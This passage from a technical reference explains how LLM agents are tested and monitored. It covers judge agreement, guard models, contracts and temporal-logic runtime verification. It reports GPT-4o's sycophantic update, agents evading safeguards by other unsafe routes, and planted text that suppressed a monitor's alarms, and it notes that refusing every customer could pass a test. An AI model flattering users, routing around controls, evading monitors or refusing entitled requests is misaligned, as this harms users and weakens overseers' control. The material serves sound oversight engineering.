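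The choice of judge also changed how much the training seemed to help. Llama Guard labelled the original model's answer unsafe and the trained model's answer safe on 252 prompts. The DeepSeek judge gave the same two labels on 146 of them (58%). It labelled nearly all of the trained model's answers safe, but also many of the original model's.

Im did not report kappa between the customer-service judge and the benchmark, but the published counts give a value of about 0.07, barely better than chance. The judge's kappa with itself is about 0.8, so passing nearly everything does not fully explain why its repeated verdicts matched.

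Kappa can also mislead when reported alone. When Im and the colleague first labelled policy compliance, they agreed on 65% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.32. They met, decided that only the state at the end of the conversation should count, and labelled everything again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa fell to 0.31 because both labellers had started answering "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Reporting the full two-by-two table avoids this problem and takes up little more space than kappa alone.

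These labels also limit how well a judge can be expected to perform. Two people with the same policy document disagreed about compliance in a quarter of cases, even after discussion. A rule that always answers "compliant" matched the final compliance labels 69% of the time, more often than any of the four evaluators. When a test and a monitor disagree about a policy, the policy itself may need fixing.

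### Guard models that define harm differently

Shen and colleagues compared a guard model with a general-purpose judge. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three guard models: Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Five language models answered 346 harmful questions, with or without Wikipedia documents supplied.

Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. The other two pairs, both involving ShieldGemma, had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. Yet all three flagged answers at fairly similar rates overall. Their flagging rates differed much more within single subjects.

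| Subject of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All 20 subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The definitions probably explain much of this. The researchers ran ShieldGemma with four policies, which covered dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Fraud fits none of them well. Llama Guard follows a longer list of hazards, and WildGuard uses broad categories that include malicious uses. A company that tested for fraud with Llama Guard and monitored with ShieldGemma would have almost no runtime monitoring for fraud, even though its dashboard would show a plausible overall rate of unsafe answers.

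Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that broad trends, such as which conditions produced more harmful answers, looked similar under all three guard models. The choice of evaluator may therefore matter little for ranking systems but a great deal for judging a particular answer. Agreement between guard models also doesn't prove that they are right. When the researchers read answers that contained the harmful information but that most of the guard models had not labelled unsafe, they found some that should probably have been flagged. In some of these, the model being tested had merely added that the information was for educational purposes.

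### Why some evaluators agree more

Agreement was higher in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 9,450 responses to jailbreak prompts in ten languages. Claude and Gemini each agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94% to 95% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.75. On a separate set of 300 responses, GPT-5.2's kappas with two human evaluators were 0.80 and 0.83.

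Even at this level of agreement, the choice of judge can change a release decision. GPT-5.2 labelled GPT-4o mini's answers unsafe on 6.6% of the prompts, while Claude did so on 9.7%. If a company refused to ship any model above 8%, GPT-4o mini would pass with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fail with Claude.

Agreement was probably higher partly because all the judges received the same policy paragraph and the same scoring scale, which ran from direct compliance with the harmful request to a clear refusal. By contrast, the guard models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* had each learned a different definition of harm. The responses were also easier to judge, since most scores fell at one end or the other.

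The second reason may matter as much as the first. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three judges, Llama Guard and two general-purpose models, to judge several kinds of conversation. Their average kappa was 0.89 for requests that mixed languages and 0.83 for jailbreaks, but only 0.44 for conversations in which the user pressed the model to agree over several turns. In those conversations, kappa was 0.80 between the two general-purpose models, but only 0.24 and 0.28 between Llama Guard and each of them. Because the judges didn't change, the type of conversation must account for the difference.

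However, the 0.44 is based on very little data. In a sample of 200 such conversations, most of the panel called only two responses unsafe, and the judges disagreed about six. The published figures are all consistent with one general model flagging two responses, the other flagging three, and Llama Guard flagging five, only one of which the general models also flagged. If Llama Guard had flagged one more of the responses that both general models flagged, its kappa would have risen from 0.28 to 0.49. The rarity of violations is also a problem for a monitor, because most of its alarms may be false.

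Agreement also seems to depend on how narrow the question is. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked a judge whether each answer matched a reference answer, it agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92. In Im's experiment, by contrast, the benchmark had the prepared answer, while the judge had to infer one from a polite conversation. No study varied the definition, the evidence and the difficulty of the cases one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. The definition and the evidence are the easiest for an engineer to control, so before replacing a judge that disagrees with a release test, it makes sense to give both the same written policy and the same record of events.

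All these figures measure disagreement on stored responses at one moment, so they don't show whether two evaluators that agree in January will still agree in June. Im's 98.2% comes from running one version of one model twice and doesn't cover what happens when a provider updates the judge. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 1% to 14% for ordinary software, because that range counts rules whose two versions conflict, while these figures count responses that get different verdicts under one rule.

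### OpenAI's untested rule against sycophancy

Measuring disagreement requires two evaluators, and sometimes a company has written a property down without building an evaluator for it. OpenAI did this with sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement with the user. On 11 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the document's instruction as "don't be sycophantic".

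Two weeks later, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

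OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts, generally had good results, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the new version anyway because users in the trial had liked it.

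The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The missing evaluation was more dangerous because of the A/B test, which measured whether users liked the model. People often like being flattered, so the violation could improve the number OpenAI was using to approve the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A team can look for the same gap by naming, for each of its written properties, the release test that would fail if the model broke it.

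OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch. In August, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported measurements from before and during live use. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model, a drop of 64%. In early tests with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Both measurements show improvements of roughly similar size, though they cover different conversations.

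## Writing a property once as a contract on each call

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no evaluator for it. Design by contract avoids that gap because programmers write the property inside the program, in a form the computer can run. Bertrand Meyer developed the approach in the 1980s for his programming language, Eiffel. A contract is a set of true-or-false conditions attached to a piece of code, so the same text can serve as a test oracle before release and as a runtime check afterwards.

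### Who is at fault when a contract fails

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of condition. A precondition must hold when a routine is called, and the caller is responsible for it. A postcondition must hold when the routine finishes, and the routine is responsible for it. An invariant must hold for an object before and after every public call. If an invariant fails, the fault lies with the code that manages the object, because nothing else is supposed to change it.

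The airline's rule fits naturally on the tool that cancels bookings:

```
FREE_WINDOW = 24 hours

cancel(booking, customer, reason)
  require
    customer is authenticated
    booking belongs to customer
    booking is at most FREE_WINDOW old
      or the airline cancelled the flight
      or the ticket is business class
      or the insurance covers reason
  ensure
    booking is cancelled
    no other booking has changed
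```

The lines under "require" are preconditions and those under "ensure" are postconditions. An invariant on the bookings database might be that a cancelled booking never holds a seat.

The language model agent is the caller. If it tries to cancel a stranger's booking, a precondition fails, and the engineers should look at the model or its prompt. If the agent makes a valid request but the tool cancels the wrong booking, a postcondition fails, and the bug is in ordinary code. If the monitor only reported "wrong cancellation", the engineers would have to work out which had happened.

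### Using the contract in testing and in production

AutoTest, a tool from Meyer's research group, uses contracts to test Eiffel programs without hand-written oracles. Meyer and five colleagues described it in *Programs That Test Themselves* (2009). The tool creates objects, calls their routines with random inputs and checks the contracts as the program runs. If an input breaks the precondition of the routine under test, AutoTest discards the call, because the caller is responsible for satisfying the precondition and AutoTest was the caller. If the input satisfies the precondition but a postcondition or invariant then fails, AutoTest has found a bug.

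If the airline copied this procedure directly, it would miss the cases that matter, because a tester who called the cancellation tool with random bookings would discard every forbidden cancellation as an invalid input. The test has to make the agent the caller. It can generate customers and bookings, let the agent decide whether to call the tool, and count every broken precondition as a failure by the agent. Estler and colleagues point out that a stricter precondition makes a routine harder to test, since more of the generated calls are invalid, but makes errors in the routine's callers easier to find.

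Using the contract as the oracle also removes the need to prepare an answer for each conversation, so the test can run on thousands of generated bookings. However, the test checks the preconditions only when the agent attempts a cancellation, so an agent that refused every customer would pass. Comparing the final database with a prepared answer, as *τ²-Bench* does, would reveal this failure, because the database would lack the cancellations that customers were entitled to.

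In production, the same text becomes a check at the start of the cancellation tool. When the airline shortens its free-cancellation window, an engineer changes `FREE_WINDOW` to 12 hours, and the next build updates both the release test and the live check, with no second file to edit.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, puts such numbers in a separately versioned "operating envelope" when they change more often than the rest of the contract. The contract refers to the envelope by an identifier. This suits the cancellation window, as long as the release test and the live system load the same version of the envelope.

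### How often contracts change

A contract can also go out of date if programmers change the code but not the contract. Estler and colleagues analysed about 7,700 revisions of 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java. In every project, revisions that changed a routine's code but not its contract were more common than revisions that changed both (p ≈ 10⁻⁶).

This result is partly automatic, because many of the routines had no contract that could change. When Estler and colleagues excluded those routines, the difference shrank but remained significant (p ≈ 0.005), and the test statistic implies that at least two projects showed the opposite difference. When programmers edited contracts, they added conditions somewhat more often than they removed them.

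A contract that nobody changes may be stable or forgotten. Estler and colleagues think serious neglect is unlikely, because developers normally run the contracts while debugging and testing, so a mismatch with the code soon causes an error. That argument doesn't cover a mismatch with the company's policy. If the airline shortens the window and nobody edits the contract, the release test and the live check will use the same wrong limit, because the specification itself is wrong.

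The study is also a weak guide to how often safety rules need editing. Most of the contracts included a check that a value was not missing, and in the C# projects 80% to 96% of preconditions did. Programmers rarely have a reason to change such a check, whereas a commercial team may change a cancellation window every year. The developers were also unusually committed to contracts. Of 44 Java projects that officially used a contract language, only six had enough contracts and revisions to qualify for the study.

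### Checks that are switched off in production

Estler and colleagues describe contract checks as normal in debugging and testing and as "possibly" also present in production, if the overhead is acceptable. This is the main way in which a single contract can still lead to two different checks. The C++26 version of the C++ programming language makes the choice explicit, with four ways to treat each contract condition:

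| Setting | Does the check run? | What happens if the condition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | Nothing |
| Observe | Yes | The program reports the violation and continues |
| Enforce | Yes | The program reports the violation and stops |
| Quick-enforce | Yes | The program stops at once, without a report |

In this reference's terms, a contract set to "observe" is a runtime monitor, and a contract set to either of the two "enforce" settings is a live control. A contract set to "ignore" stays in the source code but checks nothing.

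Suppose the airline's engineers run their release tests with "enforce" and ship with "ignore". The tests would catch an agent that breaks the 12-hour rule by cancelling an 18-hour-old booking. The live system would cancel the booking and record no violation, so the dashboard would show zero violations, as it would for an agent that followed the rule. An engineer who compared the two copies of the contract would find them identical, because only the build settings differ.

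An operations team may prefer to weaken the checks to "observe", because stopping a server over one bad cancellation would also cut off every other customer it was serving. The checks then give the same verdicts as in testing, but the forbidden cancellation still goes through. For a tool that an agent calls, it is usually better to reject only the bad call and return an error.

The C++ standards committee voted contracts into the C++26 draft in February 2025, over objections from several members, including Bjarne Stroustrup, the language's creator. One objection is that a programmer can't require in the source code that a particular check always runs. Another is that if two files built with different settings contain the same small function, the build tools may keep either compiled copy, so a check that one team enforced can disappear because another team chose the "ignore" setting. A safety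 team that relies on such a contract should therefore test the finished production build with a call that violates it.

### Contracts for language model agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the idea to agents and presents AgentAssert, a library that checks the contracts. A contract is a text file with preconditions, invariants, limits on the agent's actions and instructions for recovering from violations. Hard conditions, such as never revealing personal data, must hold at every step. Soft conditions, such as keeping a professional tone, may fail briefly.

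Because a language model can behave differently each time, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if, given that the preconditions hold:

- with probability at least p, every hard condition holds throughout the session;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft conditions satisfied falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps.

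The first requirement covers the whole session, so it is much stricter than a per-step pass rate. If an agent has a 99% chance of complying at each step, independent of the other steps, it completes 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

In the main experiment, seven models gave financial advice in 420 sessions of six turns each. Half the sessions used a contract. GPT-4o mini judged 12 conditions after every turn, whether or not the session used a contract.

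| Average over seven models | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hard conditions satisfied | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Soft conditions satisfied | 98.2% | 82.9% |
| Soft violations per session | 0.10 | 6.15 |

The improvement on hard conditions was statistically significant for only two models, Mistral Large 3 (83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (91.4% to 94.6%). This improvement is also poor evidence for runtime checking, because the software recorded hard violations without correcting them, and the agents with a contract also had its rules in their prompts. The simplest explanation is that the models followed the rules slightly better because the rules were in their prompts.

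Bhardwaj interprets the soft violations as a "transparency effect", in which the contract exposes violations that would otherwise go unseen. But the 0.10 comes from running the same evaluator over the sessions without a contract, so the evaluator should have found about six violations in each of those sessions if they were there. Either the contract made the agents break more soft rules, or the sessions with and without a contract were measured differently.

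A follow-up experiment adds to the doubt. Bhardwaj removed parts of the contract in turn and reports running new sessions for each version. Yet for each of the four models tested, soft violations per session were identical to two decimal places whether the contract was complete, lacked the recovery instructions, or lacked both the recovery instructions and the hard conditions. Separate runs of a language model should differ at least slightly.

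The study's practical findings are more useful. The checks took less than 10 milliseconds per action, excluding calls to an LLM judge, compared with one to three seconds for a typical model response, so speed is a weak reason to switch off simple checks in production. Microsoft's Azure platform blocked 40% to 60% of sessions because its content filter reacted to contract terms such as "prohibited" in the prompt. Bhardwaj softened the wording and ran the main experiments with a less strict filter. A company that did the same in testing but kept the stricter filter in production would be testing a different system from the one it deployed.

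### One contract, two verdicts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that an earlier version of AgentAssert gave two compliance rates for the same contract. One part of the library stored the agent's state as nested records, while another used flat names such as `output.pii_detected`, which records whether the output contains personal data. A condition on that field worked correctly when the library enforced the contract, but when the library measured compliance, it could not find the field and silently evaluated the condition as false.

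Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed this by converting every state to the flat format before any check reads it. They also used one piece of code to decide whether an action is allowed, whichever agent framework it comes from. If the library can't evaluate a contract, it now records that instead of counting a pass or a failure. The airline could use the same safeguard when the authentication field is missing, since a check might otherwise treat the person as either a stranger or a valid customer.

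A contract's mathematical definition can diverge too. *AgentAssay* (2026) is a framework for testing agents repeatedly, in which a passed test is meant to certify that an agent satisfies an AgentAssert contract. The agent passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is at least a threshold p. For p = 99% at 95% confidence, it would need about 300 successful runs in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

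But *AgentAssay* gives (p, δ, k) a different meaning. Its k is a number of consecutive observations, whereas Bhardwaj's is the time allowed for recovery. Its δ limits how far the agent's behaviour may drift from a reference, whereas Bhardwaj's is the tolerated share of broken soft conditions. A certificate that an agent meets one definition therefore doesn't show that it meets the other. The statistical argument covers observations within the test runs, so it applies to live customers only if their requests resemble the test inputs.

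### What a contract on one call cannot express

**Order and counts.** In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) constructed four violations that a check of only the current call misses, because every individual call is legitimate. In one, the agent issued a refund before checking the policy. In another, it made three transfers when the limit was two.

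A contract can sometimes work around this by reading stored information. The airline's condition "customer is authenticated" requires that a successful login came earlier and is still valid, which is a rule about order. The login system stores that history as a single yes-or-no value, so the contract is only as reliable as the code that sets and clears this value. Each further rule about order needs another stored value, and at some point it is simpler to write a rule that expresses the order directly.

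The airline may also want its agent to refuse no more than 2% of valid cancellation requests. A contract on each call can't check this, because no single refusal breaks the rule and a refusal produces no call to the cancellation tool, so the contract never runs. Limits on total spending have a similar problem, since each call can be cheap while the total is too high. *Agent Contracts* (2026) covers limits on resources and time by attaching the contract to an agent's whole task. It notes that stopping a model partway through a response would need support from the model's provider, so an agent can overshoot its budget before a check can stop it.

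The contract can't check the condition "the insurance covers reason" until something else interprets the customer's message, even though the condition looks as precise as the others. Bhardwaj acknowledges the same limitation in AgentAssert, which can require a tone score of at least 0.7 but needs a separate model to produce the score. AgentAssert found every violation in a benchmark of 200 artificial traces, but those traces already contained the answers, such as whether a message revealed personal data. The same contract can therefore give different verdicts in testing and production if they use different models to supply those answers.

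**Other routes to the same harm.** A contract on the cancellation tool doesn't cover the rebooking tool, which also cancels bookings. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review cautions that this finding rests on one study. The airline can cover both of its tools by attaching the contract to the database operation they share.

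## Writing a property once as a rule over the whole history

A contract on the cancellation tool can require that the customer be authenticated only because the login system keeps a yes-or-no value up to date. Runtime verification makes that tracking part of the specification. An engineer writes a rule about the order of events, and a program translates the rule into a monitor that reads the trace one event at a time. Engineers can check both recorded test conversations and live ones against the same rule.

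### From a formula to a monitor

The authentication half of the airline's rule becomes: at every cancellation, the customer has authenticated and has not logged out since. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, has an operator for "since":

```
always (cancel implies ((not logout) since authenticate))
```

"A since B" holds at a given event if B happened then or earlier and A has held at every event after B. Read literally, this means searching back through the log at each cancellation. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, describe an algorithm that looks only one step back. Let s(k) be true if the customer counts as logged in at event k. Then:

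s(k) = auth(k) or (not logout(k) and s(k − 1))

Here auth(k) is true if event k is a successful authentication, logout(k) is true if it is a logout, and s(0) is false. A cancellation at event k breaks the rule exactly when s(k) is false. The table shows the rule applied to a trace of six events.

| k | Event | auth(k) | logout(k) | s(k − 1) | s(k) | Rule broken so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
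| 1 | Account lookup | false | false | false | false | no |
| 2 | Authentication | true | false | false | true | no |
| 3 | Cancellation of booking A | false | false | true | true | no |
| 4 | Logout | false | true | true | false | no |
| 5 | Cancellation of booking B | false | false | false | false | yes |
| 6 | Authentication | true | false | false | true | yes |

At event 3, s is "false or (true and true)", which is true, so the cancellation is allowed. At event 5, s is "false or (true and false)", which is false. The second authentication makes s true again, but it comes too late for booking B.

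Havelund and Roşu's program writes this kind of code automatically. It splits the formula into its parts, evaluates the smallest first, and stores two bits for each part, one for the current event and one for the previous one. The airline's formula has six parts (three kinds of event, the "not", the "since" and the "implies"), so the monitor needs 12 bits however long the conversation lasts. It only has to keep the value of s from one event to the next.

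If the monitor starts partway through a conversation, after the customer has logged in, s begins as false and the next valid cancellation raises an alarm. Havelund and Roşu define a weak form of "since" that also holds when B has never happened but A has held throughout. This would remove the false alarm, but a stranger who had never logged in would also pass, having never logged out. Two teams could therefore both write "not logged out since authenticating" and enforce different rules, because one team's tool uses the strong form and the other's uses the weak form.

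A real rule must also tell customers apart, because one person's login should not authorise another's cancellation. The monitoring tool MonPoly accepts rules about particular people and objects, with time limits. In simplified notation, the fuller airline rule looks like this:

```
for every customer c and booking b, always:
  cancel(c, b) implies
    ((not logout(c)) since authenticate(c))
    and (once within the last 12 hours: book(b)
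         or another fare condition holds)
```

The 12-hour window now appears in one place, next to the login rule.

### Rules that never get a final verdict

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives a finite trace one of three verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if no continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The rule determines which of these verdicts a monitor can ever reach.

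| Rule | Can a finite trace prove a violation? | Can it prove that the rule holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Only logged-in customers cancel | yes | no |
| The customer eventually receives the refund | no | yes |
| The customer authenticates at some point, and nobody cancels before then | yes | yes |
| Every refund request eventually gets an answer | no | no |

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the rule in the last row. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a rule of the same form, in which every request must eventually be acknowledged. Whatever the log contains so far, the next request might wait forever, or the agent might answer everything from now on, so the monitor returns "inconclusive" after every event. If a dashboard displays that as "no violations found", it will show the same result for an agent that answers every request and for one that answers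 none.

Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no continuation leads to a true or false verdict, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly traces. Every safety property is monitorable in this sense, and so are some other properties, including the one in the third row of the table.

A verdict can also become impossible partway through a history. Suppose a policy requires that either the customer's first message asks for a human, or every refund request eventually gets an answer. If the first message asks for a human, the verdict is permanently "true". If it asks for anything else, no later event can produce a verdict. Amjad and colleagues would call this rule weakly monitorable, because at least one finite trace gets a verdict. Under Bauer and colleagues' stricter definition, it isn't monitorable. An engineer who reads that a tool accepts "monitorable" rules should check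 which definition its makers use.

As with the refund, the usual repair is a deadline, which a monitor can check if the log has reliable timestamps.

### The same formula before and after release

Bauer and colleagues point out that a test oracle acts as a monitor when it watches the system and checks general properties. Before release, the airline's engineers replay recorded test conversations through the monitor, and after release the same monitor reads live events. As with a contract, one edit to the cancellation window changes both checks. The airline still has to write or generate the test conversations, and some methods also use the automaton built from a formula to generate test inputs.

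The two checks can return different verdicts even when they use the same formula. Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which uses one library of temporal rules both to block an agent's tool calls and to score finished traces. They prove that if a rule is a safety property and its assumptions about the agent's surroundings hold, a finished trace fails exactly when a live monitor would have reported a violation at some point during the run.

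The guarantee does not cover a rule such as "after every cancellation, the agent eventually sends a confirmation". Suppose the agent cancels a booking, says goodbye and sends no confirmation. The release test fails the conversation because it is complete, but the live monitor can't yet report a violation because a confirmation could still follow. ContrAgent therefore runs an extra check when the session ends. The airline would then have to define the end of a session, which is easy for a scripted customer but harder for someone who closes the app and comes back the next morning.

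Differences between monitoring programs can matter as well. Bauer and colleagues compare three formulas:

- always p
- always (p or, at the next event, false)
- always (p or, eventually, false)

All three formulas mean the same thing, because "false" can never come true. However, some monitors rewrite the formula after each event into whatever is still required. When p fails, such a monitor can turn the third formula into "eventually false" and wait indefinitely for it to come true. With the second formula, it reports the violation one event late.

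Bauer and colleagues' own method avoids both problems by building an automaton that gives a verdict at the earliest possible event. ContrAgent uses rewriting in its live checks, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that its correct reports can come late. A program that translates English into formulas might produce something equivalent to "eventually false", even though few people would type it. If the release test used one method and the monitor used the other, they could disagree about the same formula.

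Live controls add another difference, because blocking an action changes the history. Suppose the agent tries to cancel a booking before the customer logs in. The control blocks the call, the customer logs in, and the agent tries again. A monitor that treats the blocked attempt as a permanent violation will also reject the second, valid request. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates attempts from effects for this reason. Its system, AgenticRV, can check whether the current request is acceptable given what has happened, and keep the blocked attempt in the audit record.

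The airline has to make the same choice for the release test. This agent passes if the test inspects only the final database and fails if it counts attempts. Either policy is reasonable, but the test and the monitor have to use the same one or their pass rates will not be comparable.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written customer-service procedures. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash acted safely on 32% of the tasks that the procedures forbade. With ContrAgent blocking bad calls, that figure rose to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedures in the prompt instead raised the safety figure to 94% but cut success on permitted tasks to 64%. The results also include a discrepancy between live and replayed checks.

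Yet when Xiao and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded SOPBench traces from the same model, the rules caught only 55% of 95 unsafe traces. The researchers attribute the missed violations in such replays to gaps in what the rules cover, but those gaps should have weakened the live control too. The live trials and the recordings may have involved different tasks or different definitions of "unsafe", so this doesn't prove that the rules work differently live and in replay. Anyone who plans to use one library for both should still find the cause first. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software that ContrAgent grew out of.

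### Checking real service logs against a specification

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has applied one specification at several stages of development. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe the company's use of P, a programming language in which engineers model a system as state machines that exchange messages. One team used P while changing the S3 storage service so that a read always returns the latest write. By checking the model, the team removed several design bugs before release, but a correct design does not guarantee that the finished program follows it.

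In 2023, AWS built a tool called PObserve to check that. PObserve takes logs from integration tests or from production and checks whether the P specification allows the behaviour they record. It works on logs after the fact, so it is a monitor and not a live control. The documentation for P describes three steps before the check itself:

1. A parser converts the service's log entries into events with timestamps.
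2. A sequencer sorts the events from different machines into one stream.
3. A distributor sends each specification the events it needs.

Engineers have to supply the parser as well as the specification, and what the check means depends on both. Suppose the airline used PObserve, and a new version of its login service renamed the logout entry. If the parser skipped the unfamiliar name, s would stay true after a logout, and the monitor would pass cancellations that it should flag. If the parser lost authentications instead, valid cancellations would raise alarms. As before, the team would probably notice the false alarms and miss the cancellations that were wrongly passed.

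Sorting events by timestamp can also put them in the wrong order. If a customer logs in one second before cancelling, but the login server's clock runs two seconds fast, the sorted stream shows the cancellation first. A test that runs everything on one machine would never reveal this.

Brooker and Desai say that checking the running system makes the investment in a formal specification much more valuable, but they do not report how many bugs PObserve has found. A separate project, presented in 2025, gives more direct evidence that such checks find bugs. The researchers studied a compiler that turns a formal design into a working program, so the design and the code already had a single source. They recorded traces from several distributed systems and checked them against the designs. They found nine previously unknown bugs in the software meant to keep design and code consistent, including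 one in the compiler.

Generating a test and a monitor from one rule keeps two people from writing the rule differently, but the generator may still translate it wrongly. Wrong assumptions about the environment and configuration mistakes can also make the generated code behave differently from the design, and reading the shared specification will not reveal these errors.

NASA has tools for the earlier step of turning a written requirement into a formula. In FRET, an engineer writes requirements in a restricted form of English, with fixed fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. For the airline, a requirement might be "when a cancellation occurs, the agent shall immediately satisfy logged_in". FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic. Copilot, another NASA tool, turns monitor specifications into C code that can run on small embedded computers,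 and a third tool, Ogma, connects the two. The restricted grammar removes some ambiguity, but somebody still has to decide which logged events make "logged_in" true.

### How much recorded agent traces can support

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well temporal rules work on traces from language model agents by running MonPoly on existing traces from three safety benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents read hostile instructions while doing ordinary tasks. In STAC, a series of individually ordinary tool calls ends in a harmful one. R-Judge contains labelled records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour.

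The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, disabling a protection, spending money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

| Benchmark | Harmful traces flagged | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the benchmark |
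| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The first column of percentages is recall, the share of harmful traces that the rules caught. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common harmful traces are. On R-Judge, where just over half the records are unsafe, 71 of the 115 alarms (62%) were correct. Precision would be far lower on live traffic. If one run in 100 were a successful attack and the AgentDojo rates held, only about 2.4% of alarms would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using these rules to select cases for human review, not to block actions.

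They also report a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84 for a preparatory step, in which a program sorted 54 tool names into kinds of action. These figures do not measure the monitor's performance.

The false alarms occurred mainly because the AgentDojo traces contained no approvals. In that benchmark, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. A rule that requires approval before every payment therefore flags every payment, and a simple list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. None of the three benchmarks recorded real timestamps, so rules like the 12-hour window could not run on them.

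Customer-service traces are more promising. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 traces from τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. The τ-bench policy tells agents to get the user's confirmation before changing the database. In 52.5% of the traces, the user explicitly gave permission before such a change. But users gave these approvals in ordinary chat messages, and none of the 26 tools recorded them. As with the insurance condition, something else would have to interpret a message such as "fine, go ahead" before a rule could use it.

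More specific rules did better when the trace contained the information they needed. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rule flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues replaced it with a rule that flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data. False alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, while recall fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample of 25 runs is small, but across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

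This gain depended on the record being reliable. An attacker could plant text in what the agent read so that an unknown recipient appeared to be known, which suppressed 94% of the banking rule's alarms. Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule by counting a recipient as known only if the name came from the reply to a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted text then suppressed none of the alarms, and the repair did not reduce recall or add false alarms.

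The original and repaired rules performed identically when there was no attacker. If one had been the release test and the other the monitor, comparing them on ordinary traffic would have shown no difference. The difference would have appeared only on traces from this kind of attack.

Xiao and colleagues did much better on R-Judge, with an average precision of 97% and recall of 87%. Both studies used temporal rules without a language model in the checking step, so the difference probably comes from the rules. Xiao and colleagues derived theirs from R-Judge's own list of risks, and their system can search for patterns in messages as well as in tool calls. Kekatos and colleagues fixed five general rules in advance and used them on every benchmark. Because the higher figures come from rules written for a known set of risks, the lower ones are a better guide to how well rules work on unfamiliar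 cases.

Rules over the whole history can also catch faults that a check of the final result misses. Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules from the *τ²-Bench* policies and applied them to recorded traces. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks on all four attempts when judged by outcome alone, depending on the domain. When every attempt also had to follow the rules, the figure was zero in all three domains.

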